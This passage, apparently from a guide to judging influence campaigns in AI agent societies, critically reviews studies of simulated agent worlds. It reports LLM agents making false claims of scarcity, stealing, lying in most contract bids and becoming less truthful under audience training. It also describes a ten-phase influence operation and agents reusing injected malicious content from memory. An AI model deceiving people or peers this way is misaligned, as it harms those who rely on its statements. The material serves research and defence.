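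An effect at one level does not reliably predict the effect at the next. Members may stop buying because everyone else has, even if they don't believe the story. A tiny change in average belief can also reverse a decision if the change occurs in the councillor who holds the deciding vote.

### Destabilisation as loss of function

Destabilisation is a measurable loss in a society's ability to agree, trade, govern itself or survive. A society can change its policy without becoming less stable. If a campaign persuades villagers to lower their taxes, and they do it by a lawful vote, their institutions have worked, even if the decision was a bad one. The table gives a measure for each ability in the definition and a reason the measure might mislead.

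| Function | Measure | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Governing | Share of members voting, and share of proposals that reach a valid decision | Members may have good reasons to block a proposal |
| Trading | Number of trades, and share of agreed trades that both sides deliver | A poor harvest also reduces trade |
| Trusting | Share of true messages that members accept, minus the share of false ones | The messages may have become harder to check |
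| Deciding correctly | Share of group decisions that match the recorded state of the world | The questions may have become harder |
| Surviving | Members still alive and active | Members may run out of resources unaided |

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is a broad attempt to measure how well an agent society functions. It ran five separate worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents needed energy to stay alive, could earn credits or give them away, and passed laws at a town hall if at least 70% voted in favour. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but agents had tools for the first three.

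The eleven indicators used by Akkil and colleagues cover survival, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, lies and similar misconduct, and newly invented tools. Some of these are weak measures of stability, since a society can function well while its members write fewer blog posts. Others are open to interpretation. For example, Akkil and colleagues consider 55% to 85% of votes in favour healthy and describe anything higher as rubber-stamping, but agents may vote in favour 98% of the time because they settle their disagreements beforehand.

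| World | Alive at the end | Voting and laws | Crimes | Confirmed false claims of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour; 32 new articles | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 new articles | Rose throughout | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | No new articles | Rose quickly until the population died | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes cast | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 new articles | 237 | 7 |

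Two of the five societies died out with no rival present, one of them within four days. If the Grok world had collapsed after a hostile campaign, an observer without a baseline would probably have blamed the campaign. The table shows one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had the same general outcome but different figures, so a small difference between two runs is weak evidence of any effect.

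### False claims of scarcity

The lies in the last column followed a pattern in which an agent told its peers that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed just one credit, while the credit ledger showed that it had credits to spend. In the Grok world, an agent called Mira held about 15 credits while announcing that it was dying. These lies exploit generosity, and if they become common, members could refuse to help an agent that really is dying.

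Akkil and colleagues first had a language model flag suspicious actions, then compared the flags with the ledger and other records. In the mixed world, only 12 of 28 flags for deception remained after this check. The model had flagged truthful complaints about theft and arson as fabrications, so an unchecked count would have included agents who were reporting real crimes.

The comparison between worlds is less reliable. A claim that an agent repeated to five peers counted five times, and the Claude world's 29 flags came from only about six episodes. The Claude agents also lived longer. Ten agents over 15 days makes 150 agent-days, so their 18 false claims come to 0.12 per agent-day. The Grok agents had at most 40 agent-days, so their 4 false claims come to at least 0.10. By this measure, agents in the two worlds made false claims at about the same rate, and the Claude world's total was higher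 mostly because its agents survived longer.

### The mixed world

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents from different model families changed one another's conduct, an effect they call normative drift. If so, contact alone might have some of a campaign's effects on a rival society. The trade publication Verdict repeated their example of agents based on Claude, which took up intimidation and theft in a world shared with other model families after behaving well on their own.

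The evidence for that example is thin. The two Claude agents committed one assault and two thefts in 8,168 actions. Kade, whose role description told it to take risks that others avoid, committed all three crimes. Grok agents changed more, and for the better. Crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. Law-abiding neighbours may have restrained them, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, so a difference in roles could explain part of the fall.

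The agents' assigned roles also make it harder to call their crimes unprompted. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the crimes in the mixed world, and Flora's role description suggested using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Akkil and colleagues argue that crime depended more on the model than on the role, since Kade had a far higher crime rate when played by Grok in the Grok world. But the agents around Kade were also different there, so the comparison can't isolate the model's effect.

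All six authors work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company helps small businesses build AI applications. It therefore has a commercial interest in how people think about agents and their safeguards. The company released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts, but five worlds of ten agents are too few to support general claims about how any of these models behaves in groups.

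### Comparing a campaign with its absence

None of these worlds faced an organised campaign. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns on a social network and compared each with a matched baseline. The population included 10,000 "civilians", the ordinary users whose attitudes the software measured. Another 1,000 agents, the "IO operators", ran the campaign from public accounts, guided by a manager that civilians couldn't see. All of them ran on Gemma 4 31B.

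The campaign had ten phases, a finer division than the six stages described earlier. The campaign agents studied the population during reconnaissance and drafted messages with the manager during narrative design, posting nothing in either phase. They then set up their accounts (infrastructure) and published their first campaign posts (content production). In the laundering phase, they could relay existing campaign material, which lengthens the path between a message and its source. They joined civilians' conversations during integration and repeated the material more widely during amplification. During absorption, they stepped back while it circulated. In adaptation, the manager reviewed progress and could send the campaign back to an earlier phase. The last phase, evaluation, produced the summaries.

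A campaign post did nothing until a civilian came across it in a feed or a search. If the encounter met the study's criteria, the software created an exposure record, and a model grader rated the post's relevance, direction, persuasiveness and its own confidence in the reading. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude, and the software changed it by

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × rate × direction × confidence

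For example, take a post with a persuasiveness of 0.6, from a source that the civilian trusts at 0.5. The rate is 0.1, the grader's confidence is 0.8 and all the other factors are 1:

0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.024

A civilian with a score of 5 moves to 5.024. If the post points the other way, the direction is −1 and the score falls to 4.976. Seeing the same post again moves the score less. With a decay factor of 0.5, for instance, the second encounter would add 0.012 and the third 0.006, and the repetition weight would keep shrinking until it reached a fixed minimum.

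The baseline had the same civilians, platform and scoring rules, but no campaign agents and no manager. Olejnik and colleagues call the difference directional lift:

lift = q × [(change in average score with the campaign) − (change without it)]

Here q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it, so a positive lift means movement in the intended direction. If average trust fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with a campaign meant to lower it, and from 6.0 to 5.8 without one, the lift would be −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2) = 0.3.

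The experiment had 13 matched pairs for each of two campaign designs. One promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other attacked trust in public institutions.

| Aim | Lift on the ten-point scale | Exposures that changed a score | Civilians' measured posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
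| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The test assumes that if a campaign has no effect, each pair is equally likely to show a difference in either direction. The probability that all 13 differences would point the same way is then 2/2¹³, or about 0.0002. With five pairs, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however large the effect, so a judge needs at least six matched pairs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test.

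A low p-value shows that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be small. These lifts are 1.3% to 3.4% of the scale, even though the campaign agents reached about half the civilians. The average can also hide division. In the runs about public institutions, the spread of civilians' scores was 3.87 without the campaign and 4.71 with it, a rise of 22%. If some members of a society lose all trust while others keep theirs, a law that needs broad support may fail even though average trust has barely changed.

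The insect and Russia campaigns show why belief and behaviour need separate measures. Their lifts in belief were almost equal, but civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about insects. The study didn't count topics in the runs without a campaign, so it can't show how much of this talk the campaigns caused. It also had no council, market or treasury that a campaign could damage, so its results cover reach, belief and conversation but don't directly measure destabilisation.

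### How much the update rule decides in advance

When a civilian sees a post that the grader rates as relevant and persuasive, and all the factors are above zero, the formula always moves the civilian's score in the post's direction. The civilian cannot find the argument weak, ask for evidence or turn against the sender. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents would be persuaded, because the designers built persuasion into the formula.

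The simulation still determined who encountered which posts, what the campaign agents wrote and how the grader rated it. In the runs about public institutions, each civilian had about 60 measured exposures, and about 54 of them changed its score. If each of these had lowered trust by 0.024, the total would have been about 1.3 points, roughly four times the lift. Most changes must have been smaller, cancelled one another out or had equivalents in the baseline. IO Factory is most useful for tracing how posts lead to changes in scores, and Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

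The same messages would produce a different lift if the rate were different. Doubling the rate would double each individual change, at least until scores reached 0 or 10. Comparisons between two campaigns under the same rule are therefore more trustworthy than the lifts themselves. A judge could measure persuasion without such a rule by questioning copies of the civilians and using the model's own answers.

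Runs with a campaign also had 1,000 more accounts than the baseline runs, all able to post, comment and follow people, so part of the lift could come from a busier network. A better comparison would replace the campaign agents with 1,000 equally active but honest newcomers, as in the null comparison described earlier.

Olejnik and colleagues also report a "coordinated posting score", which was 1.000 in every run with a campaign. The main text doesn't give the score's formula or its value for the baselines. A score that never varies can't distinguish a disciplined campaign from a disorganised one, and without baseline values readers can't tell whether ordinary civilians would also have scored 1.

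### One false witness

Some harm is easier to measure because the correct answer is known and no formula sets the effect of a message. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of five agents a story about an object, such as a turnip, that people moved from one container to another. Together the agents had enough information to work out where the object ended up, but each saw only some of the moves, so they had to exchange testimony. They discussed it for three rounds and then voted privately.

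Each of 120 stories had an honest version and a deceptive one. In both, two agents saw the last move. The only difference was that one of them lied about it in the deceptive version, as instructed. Groups running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 produced 360 runs of each version. The count excluded the agent that played the liar and required three of the other four to agree.

In the honest version, 72.5% of groups reached a majority for the truth, compared with 14.2% in the deceptive version. Grok-4.5 had the best record in honest groups and the worst in deceived ones, so being good at pooling information doesn't necessarily protect a society from deception.

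About 85% of the final gap existed after agents read the testimony but before they discussed it. Discussion then raised the rate of true majorities in honest groups by about 11 percentage points. In groups with a liar, it mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the false answer, which rose by about 16 points. Measuring only the final vote would miss this difference in the effect of discussion.

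The second witness reported the truth throughout. Agents mentioned the two witnesses' testimony about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's account and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's. Even among agents whose statements drew on both accounts, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

These figures may overstate how gullible the agents were. Yan and colleagues told them that at most one participant might be unreliable, and designed each false account to leave two consistent explanations, one in which the liar was unreliable and one in which the honest witness was. A careful agent could not always tell which was right, so "unknown" was sometimes a reasonable answer. About half of the groups that missed the truth reached no agreement. The other half, about 43% of all deceived groups, settled on the false location.

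A campaign can impair how a society functions by leading it to a wrong decision, such as attacking the wrong neighbour, or by weakening its ability to govern itself, so that it can't decide whether to attack at all. Any measure of damage should record the two separately, especially since a campaign may aim for only one of them.

### After the deceiver has gone

Removing the liar did little to repair the damage. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the lying witness testified and then left before the discussion. The four honest agents reached a true majority in 37 of 120 stories, compared with 93 when the witness left without saying anything useful. They therefore had enough evidence without the witness in most stories, but a single false statement often kept them from using it well, even with nobody left to defend the statement.

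By the last round, 273 of the agents' statements still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of those endorsed its answer. Keeping the liar in the group spread the story further but changed the final result only slightly. The type of lie mattered more: inventing an extra move did the most harm, exaggerating how long one had watched mostly prevented agreement, and passing off an old report as new was the easiest to recover from. Expelling the thirty traders might therefore do little for a society whose agents have already written the traders' story into their notes.

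Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes a longer experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers ran eight worlds of ten agents each for 16 days. They hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the worlds resisted all three attacks. Some agents recognised the malicious content, warned their neighbours and then went on using it. In one case, agents returned to a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack because they had stored it in memory, so a check straight after the attack could have missed the danger.

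In every world affected by the false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking. This may be less serious than it sounds. If each of ten agents independently has a 25% chance of acting without checking, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. The share of agents that acted without checking, and the harm their mistakes caused the others, would measure the damage better than the number of worlds with at least one failure.

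Emergence World 2, the successor to Emergence's first experiment, also injected false information. Emergence released the results in September 2026. According to Barkley, seven identical worlds, each with different models, ran for 16 days and faced phishing and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false claims from other agents without checking them and voted to "kill" one of the group. The eight-world study may be part of the same research, since the length and the attacks match, but Techno-Science does not name the researchers and the number of worlds differs.

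Barkley's account doesn't establish that the false claims caused the vote. Agents could already vote to remove one another in the first experiment, and Verdict mentions an agent that voted to remove itself and its partner when no misinformation had been planted. To show that misinformation was responsible, researchers would need to run matched worlds with and without it and count the removal votes in each.

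### The cost of general distrust

A society can protect itself from lies by believing nothing, but it then loses the benefit of true messages. Yan and colleagues tested something close to this by adding three observers with no first-hand evidence. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a majority for the truth about as often as the participants did (32 runs versus 31), but a majority for the false answer much less often (18 runs versus 51).

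When the observers joined the discussion, they mentioned both witnesses but rarely endorsed either. False majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but true majorities also became rarer. The observers made the group more cautious without making it better at telling the witnesses apart. This caution is useful if a wrong decision would start a war, but harmful if the group has to choose a route before nightfall.

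A numerical example shows the harm distrust can do. Suppose members of a society normally receive 90 true reports a week, and a rival adds 10 false ones. Acting on a true report gains 1 point, acting on a false one loses 5, and checking any report loses 0.2.

| Response | Gain from true reports | Loss from false reports | Cost of checking | Total | Loss compared with no campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
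| Believe everything | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Believe nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Check everything | 90 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

The society that believes nothing has the largest loss, although it accepts none of the false reports. If the judge counted only false beliefs, this society would appear unharmed.

A rival can also make general distrust the sensible choice for a society that can't check reports. In this example, members would lose 5 × 18 = 90 from 18 false reports, which cancels everything they gain from the true ones. With more than 18, they would do better to ignore all reports. The rival needs to supply only a sixth of the messages to reach the break-even point, and it doesn't need any particular lie to be convincing.

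To measure distrust, the judge can send members messages whose truth is already known and calculate

discernment = share of true messages accepted − share of false messages accepted

Before a campaign, members might accept 90% of true messages and 40% of false ones, a difference of 50 points in discernment. If they accept 50% and 10% afterwards, discernment has fallen to 40 points. They are harder to fool, but they now reject half of the true messages they receive. The judge should repeat the test some weeks after the campaign, since members may go on ignoring honest neighbours long after the last false report.

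### Committed truth-tellers and investigators

Checking was the best response in that example, but someone has to do it and supply the resources. One proposal is to add a minority of agents that always tell the truth, in the hope that others will copy them. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, tested this idea in a mathematical model without language models and found that adding such agents can make deception more common.

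The 900 agents are deceivers, truth-tellers or investigators. Investigators are honest too, but they give up some payoff to verify what others say. Payoffs measure an agent's advantage over the agent it meets, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. In the main case, a deceiver gains 0.1 against a truth-teller, and an investigator gains 0.15 against a deceiver. A truth-teller gains 0.25 against an investigator because only the investigator gives up payoff to verify.

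Each type therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Agents tend to copy neighbours that do better. An agent with payoff P₁ copies one with payoff P₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^((P₁ − P₂)/0.1))

A truth-teller with a payoff of −0.1 would copy a deceiver with a payoff of 0.1 about 88% of the time. Deceivers then multiply until investigators gain by exploiting them. Truth-tellers next do better than investigators, because checking lowers an investigator's payoff, and the deceivers return.

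Song and colleagues fixed some agents permanently as truth-tellers or investigators and watched how the rest changed. They compared a grid where each agent has four neighbours, a "scale-free" network where a few agents have many links, and a network where every agent is linked to every other. The table shows the size of this committed minority that had the strongest effect.

| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the other agents | Committed investigators | Truth-tellers among the other agents |
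|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully linked | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Committed truth-tellers gave deceivers a permanent supply of victims because, unlike ordinary truth-tellers, they never gave up when they kept losing. When ordinary truth-tellers gave up, the deceivers that depended on them lost their income. Committed investigators made deception unprofitable, which allowed truth-tellers to persist.

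Larger minorities didn't always have larger effects. Beyond a certain size, the committed agents eliminated some of the other types and the cycle stopped, often at a point less favourable to the type that had been doing best. Song and colleagues contrast this with models of opinion, where a larger committed minority usually brings the outcome closer to its own position. In the scale-free network, a minority of 1% is only nine agents. A society in which most news passes through a few well-connected members could respond strongly to a handful of investigators, and perhaps to a handful of agents planted by a rival.

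Real agents can also remember who lied to them, avoid those agents and warn others, so committed truth-tellers might be much less exposed than the model implies. Agents might also behave differently if their payoffs depended on their own gains instead of their advantage over others. Above all, the investigators in the model never make mistakes. A real investigator that accused 49 innocent agents for every 18 guilty ones, like the detector in the earlier example, could spread the distrust that the campaign was trying to create.

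## Telling a campaign from ordinary competition

An investigator that mistakes ordinary rivalry for a hostile campaign accuses honest agents and spreads distrust. To avoid this, it needs to know how rivals communicate in ordinary competition. They boast, stay vague, choose which facts to mention and try to change one another's plans. Economic models explain why much of this happens even without deception.

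### Why rivals are vague

Cheap talk is communication that uses none of the sender's resources and binds nobody, such as telling a neighbour that the harvest was poor. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things.

Suppose a town is short of grain by some amount between 0 and 100 tonnes, with every amount equally likely, and only the town knows the figure. A neighbour wants to send exactly what is missing, but the town wants 10 tonnes more than that. If the neighbour believed exact figures, the town would add 10 to each one, so exact figures aren't credible. The town can still credibly say whether the shortage is "small" or "large". If *c* is the boundary between the two, the neighbour sends the average of the range it hears about, which is c/2 after "small" and (c + 100)/2 after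 "large". A town that is short by exactly *c* must like both responses equally, so the amount it wants has to lie halfway between them:

c + 10 = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 100)/2]

This gives c = 30. The neighbour sends 15 tonnes after "small" and 65 after "large", and neither side can do better by using finer categories. If the town wanted only 1 extra tonne, it could credibly use up to seven categories. If it wanted 25 or more, the neighbour would learn nothing from any message.

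A judge should expect vague wording from agents whose interests differ, and it isn't a sign of deception by itself. Two towns bidding for one contract can tell each other almost nothing credible, so most of the messages that matter go to the client.

The model assumes that both sides work out each other's incentives correctly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews research that found people often don't. Human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and receivers may trust a biased message too much or too little. Language models may make similar mistakes, so the judge still has to check what the listener concluded.

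### Persuasion without a lie

A sender can also change a decision by choosing what evidence to produce. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow called this Bayesian persuasion in 2011, and their best-known example involves a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence everyone goes free.

The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The prosecutor tells the court how the investigation works and reports every result truthfully. When the result points to guilt,

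P(guilty) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The court therefore convicts all 60 of these defendants, twice as many as are guilty. It reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as with no investigation, whereas a thorough investigation would have made every verdict right. The prosecutor got these convictions without anyone lying, so influence that works against what the receiver wants is not proof of deception.

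Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, give the general condition for a receiver to follow a recommendation, known as the obedience constraint:

Σ P(w) × π(a | w) × [u(a, w) − u(a′, w)] ≥ 0

P(w) is the probability of state of the world *w*, π(a | w) is how often the sender recommends action *a* in that state, and *u* is the receiver's payoff. The sum runs over all states, and the condition must hold for every alternative action a′. In the prosecutor's case, convicting the guilty adds 0.3 and convicting the innocent subtracts 0.3, so the court is barely willing to convict.

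Li and colleagues apply this theory to language models that write recommendation letters and argue in court. They also point out that repeated interaction can replace a public commitment, because each side learns the other's strategy. A society that has traded with its neighbour for a hundred rounds may know which facts the neighbour tends to leave out.

The prosecutor resembles the storekeeper who said "empty" on half the days when the store was full. Both send a signal that is sometimes misleading, and both benefit when the listener acts on it. But the storekeeper's message is false, while the prosecutor's report is accurate and the court knows how to interpret it. Skyrms's account, which is based on probabilities and payoffs, does not easily distinguish the two cases. When an innocent defendant's result points to guilt, the report raises the court's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5,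 and the prosecutor benefits.

The prosecutor deceives the court by secretly departing from the announced method. Suppose the prosecutor investigates each defendant twice, independently, and reports guilt if either result indicates it. Now 1 − (4/7)² ≈ 67% of innocent defendants get a report of guilt, and the probability that a defendant with such a report is guilty is only 0.39. The court still thinks it is 0.5 and convicts 77 people. Each reported result really occurred, but the court has a false belief about how the prosecutor obtained it. When a town quotes favourable inspections, a judge should therefore look for the inspections it didn't quote.

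### Wanting to win and wanting the other side to lose

A seller who lies to get a sale wants something for itself, but a rival may lie to make another society worse off, even if the lie also hurts the rival. Suppose a false rumour reduces trade by 1 unit for the town that spreads it and by 3 units for its neighbour. A town that cares only about its own trade won't spread the rumour, but one that wants to finish ahead of its neighbour will, because its lead grows by 2 units.

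Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, modelled how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in societies of agents. Song and colleagues built on this model and report that deception became evolutionarily stable only when agents cared about doing better than others, not when they cared just about their own payoffs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost all agents use it, the few that try something else do worse and disappear.

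In Song and colleagues' simulations, payoffs measure only relative advantage. Deceiving a truth-teller adds 0.5 to the deceiver's payoff, and verifying a claim subtracts 0.25 from the investigator's. The result depends on how much deception itself subtracts from the deceiver's payoff. If it subtracts less than 0.25, deceivers do better than both truth-tellers and investigators. Between 0.25 and 0.5, each type beats one of the others and loses to the other, which produces the cycles described earlier. Above 0.5, deceivers lose to both.

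This suggests that making deception more expensive should help, but the model's penalty for exposure didn't stabilise truth-telling. The formula may be the reason. A deceiver that meets an investigator receives

(1 − penalty) × (cost of verifying − cost of deceiving)

When deceiving costs 0.4, this is −0.15 with no penalty and −0.03 with a penalty of 0.8. A higher "penalty" therefore reduces the deceiver's loss from being exposed, so the result isn't evidence against real penalties. Song and colleagues also cite *The evolution of deception* as evidence that peers who investigate and punish can help restore cooperation in sharing knowledge.

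*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) models individuals whose preferences evolve along with their ability to deceive. Its conclusion is more hopeful because essentially the only stable outcomes are efficient ones, roughly those where the players do as well as possible in total. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if a player would gain less by breaking it than they would effectively lose by deceiving.

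Two societies that compete for a single contract are close to the relative case, since one can win only if the other loses. Societies that trade every week are further from it, because either would lose a customer by ruining the other. An operator can also create the relative motive by telling agents to finish first rather than to earn as much as they can. None of these models used language models, so a judge should treat the prediction as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the population with the goal changed. A false claim is a useful warning sign when its sender loses more by making it than it could gain. Song and colleagues think that deceivers who accept a loss to harm others are probably impossible to deter.

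### Competition can produce falsehoods without a plan

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win an audience makes it less truthful. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each item, the model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose between them. They then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original facts.

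The table gives the results for that version. Each trained model competed against the same model before training, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false content before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
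| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. The link between winning and lying is weaker than the abstract suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Training a second copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from competition rather than from training alone.

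The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

If audiences reward misleading messages, a judge may find that every trader in a town has become less truthful over a season, but find no one who told them to lie.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found far more lying in its Bidding Arena, where two agents compete for a contract. Each bidder knows its own true costs, abilities and deadlines, while the client sees only what the bidders say. In the paper's example, one bidder is too slow and the other too expensive. GPT-4o chose the winner and, in a separate role, compared each statement with the bidder's private profile.

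The six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their bids, even without permission to deceive. After Ying and colleagues let each agent reflect on a session and rewrite its own strategy, the share of sessions with a false claim rose to between 90% and 98%, and win rates rose from at most 10% to between 20% and 48%. The researchers conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

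The experiment doesn't establish that. Each agent revised its strategy only once, whereas a test of stability would need many generations and a chance for honest bidders to take over. The agents also lied in most bids before they had learned anything, so there was little room for deception to emerge. The later rise in win rates is hard to interpret too, because before revision the two bidders' rates add up to no more than 12% in this setting, although the client had instructions to name one of them as the winner.

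The comparison with honesty is also weak. Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie and to win by being the best option. Gemini won every contract under these instructions, but it and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that weren't given the instructions. Since these agents weren't honest, the experiment provides little evidence about how well honest bidders do.

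The high initial rate of lying is the more useful finding, though the design encouraged it. An honest bidder often had to admit that it couldn't meet the client's needs, and a liar had no reputation to lose afterwards. When ordinary bidders lie this often, a false claim is weak evidence of a campaign. If 90% of ordinary bids and 98% of bids in a hostile campaign contain a false claim, finding one multiplies the odds of a campaign by only 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09. The matched baseline must therefore include the same competition. If the towns in the baseline had nothing to compete for, every ordinary sales lie would look like part of a campaign.

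### What rivals gain from talking

A society could respond to all this by refusing to listen to its rivals, but it might lose something. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten-round games of four kinds, from the prisoner's dilemma to a game where both players want the same thing. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent could send one non-binding sentence before each round.

Agents switched between their two possible actions in 63.8% of cases when they could not exchange messages, compared with 18.9% when they could. Lorè and colleagues call this stabilisation, which means only that agents repeated their previous action more often, whether or not the action was cooperative or the message was true. Agents that could talk also chose the cooperative action more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game, and earned 0.4 to 1.0 points more per round in games where payoffs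 ran from 0 to 5.

Most of the effect came from two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they switched actions more than 90% of the time, usually by alternating mechanically, and messages mostly stopped this. The drops for Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 were much smaller, at 14.5 and 8.3 points. In five of the 96 comparisons, messages made agents less steady. All four models are small and old by late-2026 standards.

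The experiment is therefore modest evidence that talking helps agents settle into a mutually useful pattern. It is also a reason for caution in judging whether a rival is running a campaign, since a town may change its behavior after the rival's envoy arrives simply because the two can now talk.

### Deception that the rules allow

*Readable Minds* (2026) reports 20 experiments with poker-playing agents, half of which had a memory of earlier hands. Only the agents with memory based their deceptions on a model of the particular opponent. Agents without knowledge of poker could do this too, though less precisely. In a log of ordinary trade, a false story that an agent had adapted to one listener's weaknesses would be good evidence of a plan to deceive, but in poker it is part of normal play because players accept that their opponents will bluff.

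In bargaining, too, everyone is expected to exaggerate. *Lying in negotiations* argues that every formula for choosing a fair bargain is vulnerable to a player who knows the other's preferences and lies about its own. Suppose two towns agree to set a price halfway between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. If the true figures are 4 and 14, the price is 9. A seller that knows the buyer's limit can claim it needs at least 12, which raises the price to 13. A buyer that expects this will understate its own limit. If it claims it can pay at most 8 while the seller still claims to need 12, there is no deal, though both towns would have gained from one. Expecting exaggeration protects each side from naively believing the other, but the exaggeration can still harm both.

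Advertisers also exaggerate, and how much this misleads depends on how specific the claim is. A client can't check "the finest grain in the valley" and has little reason to change its mind because of it. But if a town says "We can deliver 100 sacks a week", the client may plan around that number. If the town can deliver only 60, the fact that all advertisers boast doesn't excuse the claim.

Some people extend the excuse to any lie that everyone expects. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. Eventually the prey adapt, and once predators and mates send the signal equally often, it no longer changes anyone's estimate of who sent it. By a strict test of false belief, the predator has stopped deceiving, but the prey have lost a signal that helped them find mates. Similarly, if every bidder promises delivery within ten days, the client stops believing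 the promise and can no longer identify the bidder who means it.

### Consent, open sources and good judgement

Consent is the most natural way to distinguish a bluff from a fraud. In poker, everyone who might believe the bluff has agreed to the game. But permission to deceive often comes from someone other than the listener. In one version of the Bidding Arena, the bidders' instructions let them misrepresent themselves if it helped them win. The client's instructions didn't mention this and told it to consider how trustworthy each bidder sounded, so the client hadn't agreed to be deceived. Even an agent that has agreed may be unable to refuse, since its operator writes its prompt and can change it.

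Another test is whether the audience knows who is speaking. A client can discount a supplier's praise of its own grain, but not if the supplier pretends to be a satisfied customer. The strongest objection is that honest speakers may also need to hide their identity. A member who exposes its own leaders' campaign could face punishment if it signed the report. A statement can also be false even when the speaker is identified.

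The judge could instead ask whether the message left its audience less able to judge well. This test covers true stories that mislead, and it doesn't require knowing what the sender was thinking. However, the result depends on what the message is compared with. The prosecutor leaves the court no worse off than silence would, but much worse off than full disclosure would. If full disclosure is the standard, almost every advertiser and negotiator fails, including those that tell no lies. The lying storekeeper passes if the standard is silence, because the rival in that example did better by listening to the storekeeper than by ignoring it.

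A workable compromise is to compare the message with what the audience was entitled to expect. A bidder doesn't have to volunteer its weaknesses, but the client can expect its figures to be real and its witnesses to be independent. This standard depends on local custom, so anyone applying it needs to know what the societies have agreed and how they usually deal with each other.

### Questions that lead to a verdict

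The judge can put these considerations in order:

1. Whose decision could the message change? A client, a rival's leaders and a rival's ordinary members are different targets.
2. What would that audience conclude, and was it true when the message went out? This includes any conclusion about who was speaking and how many independent speakers there were.
3. Had the audience accepted this kind of misstatement? Permission that only the sender knew about doesn't count.
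4. Did the sender know better, or did the falsehood depend on what the sender stood to gain? If there is no evidence of either, the judge should record an error or leave the case open.
5. Did several agents act together more than they do in a rerun with the same competition, and did they hide it? The judge should ask this even if every statement was true.
6. Did someone with authority in the society order or pay for it?
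7. What changed compared with the matched baseline?

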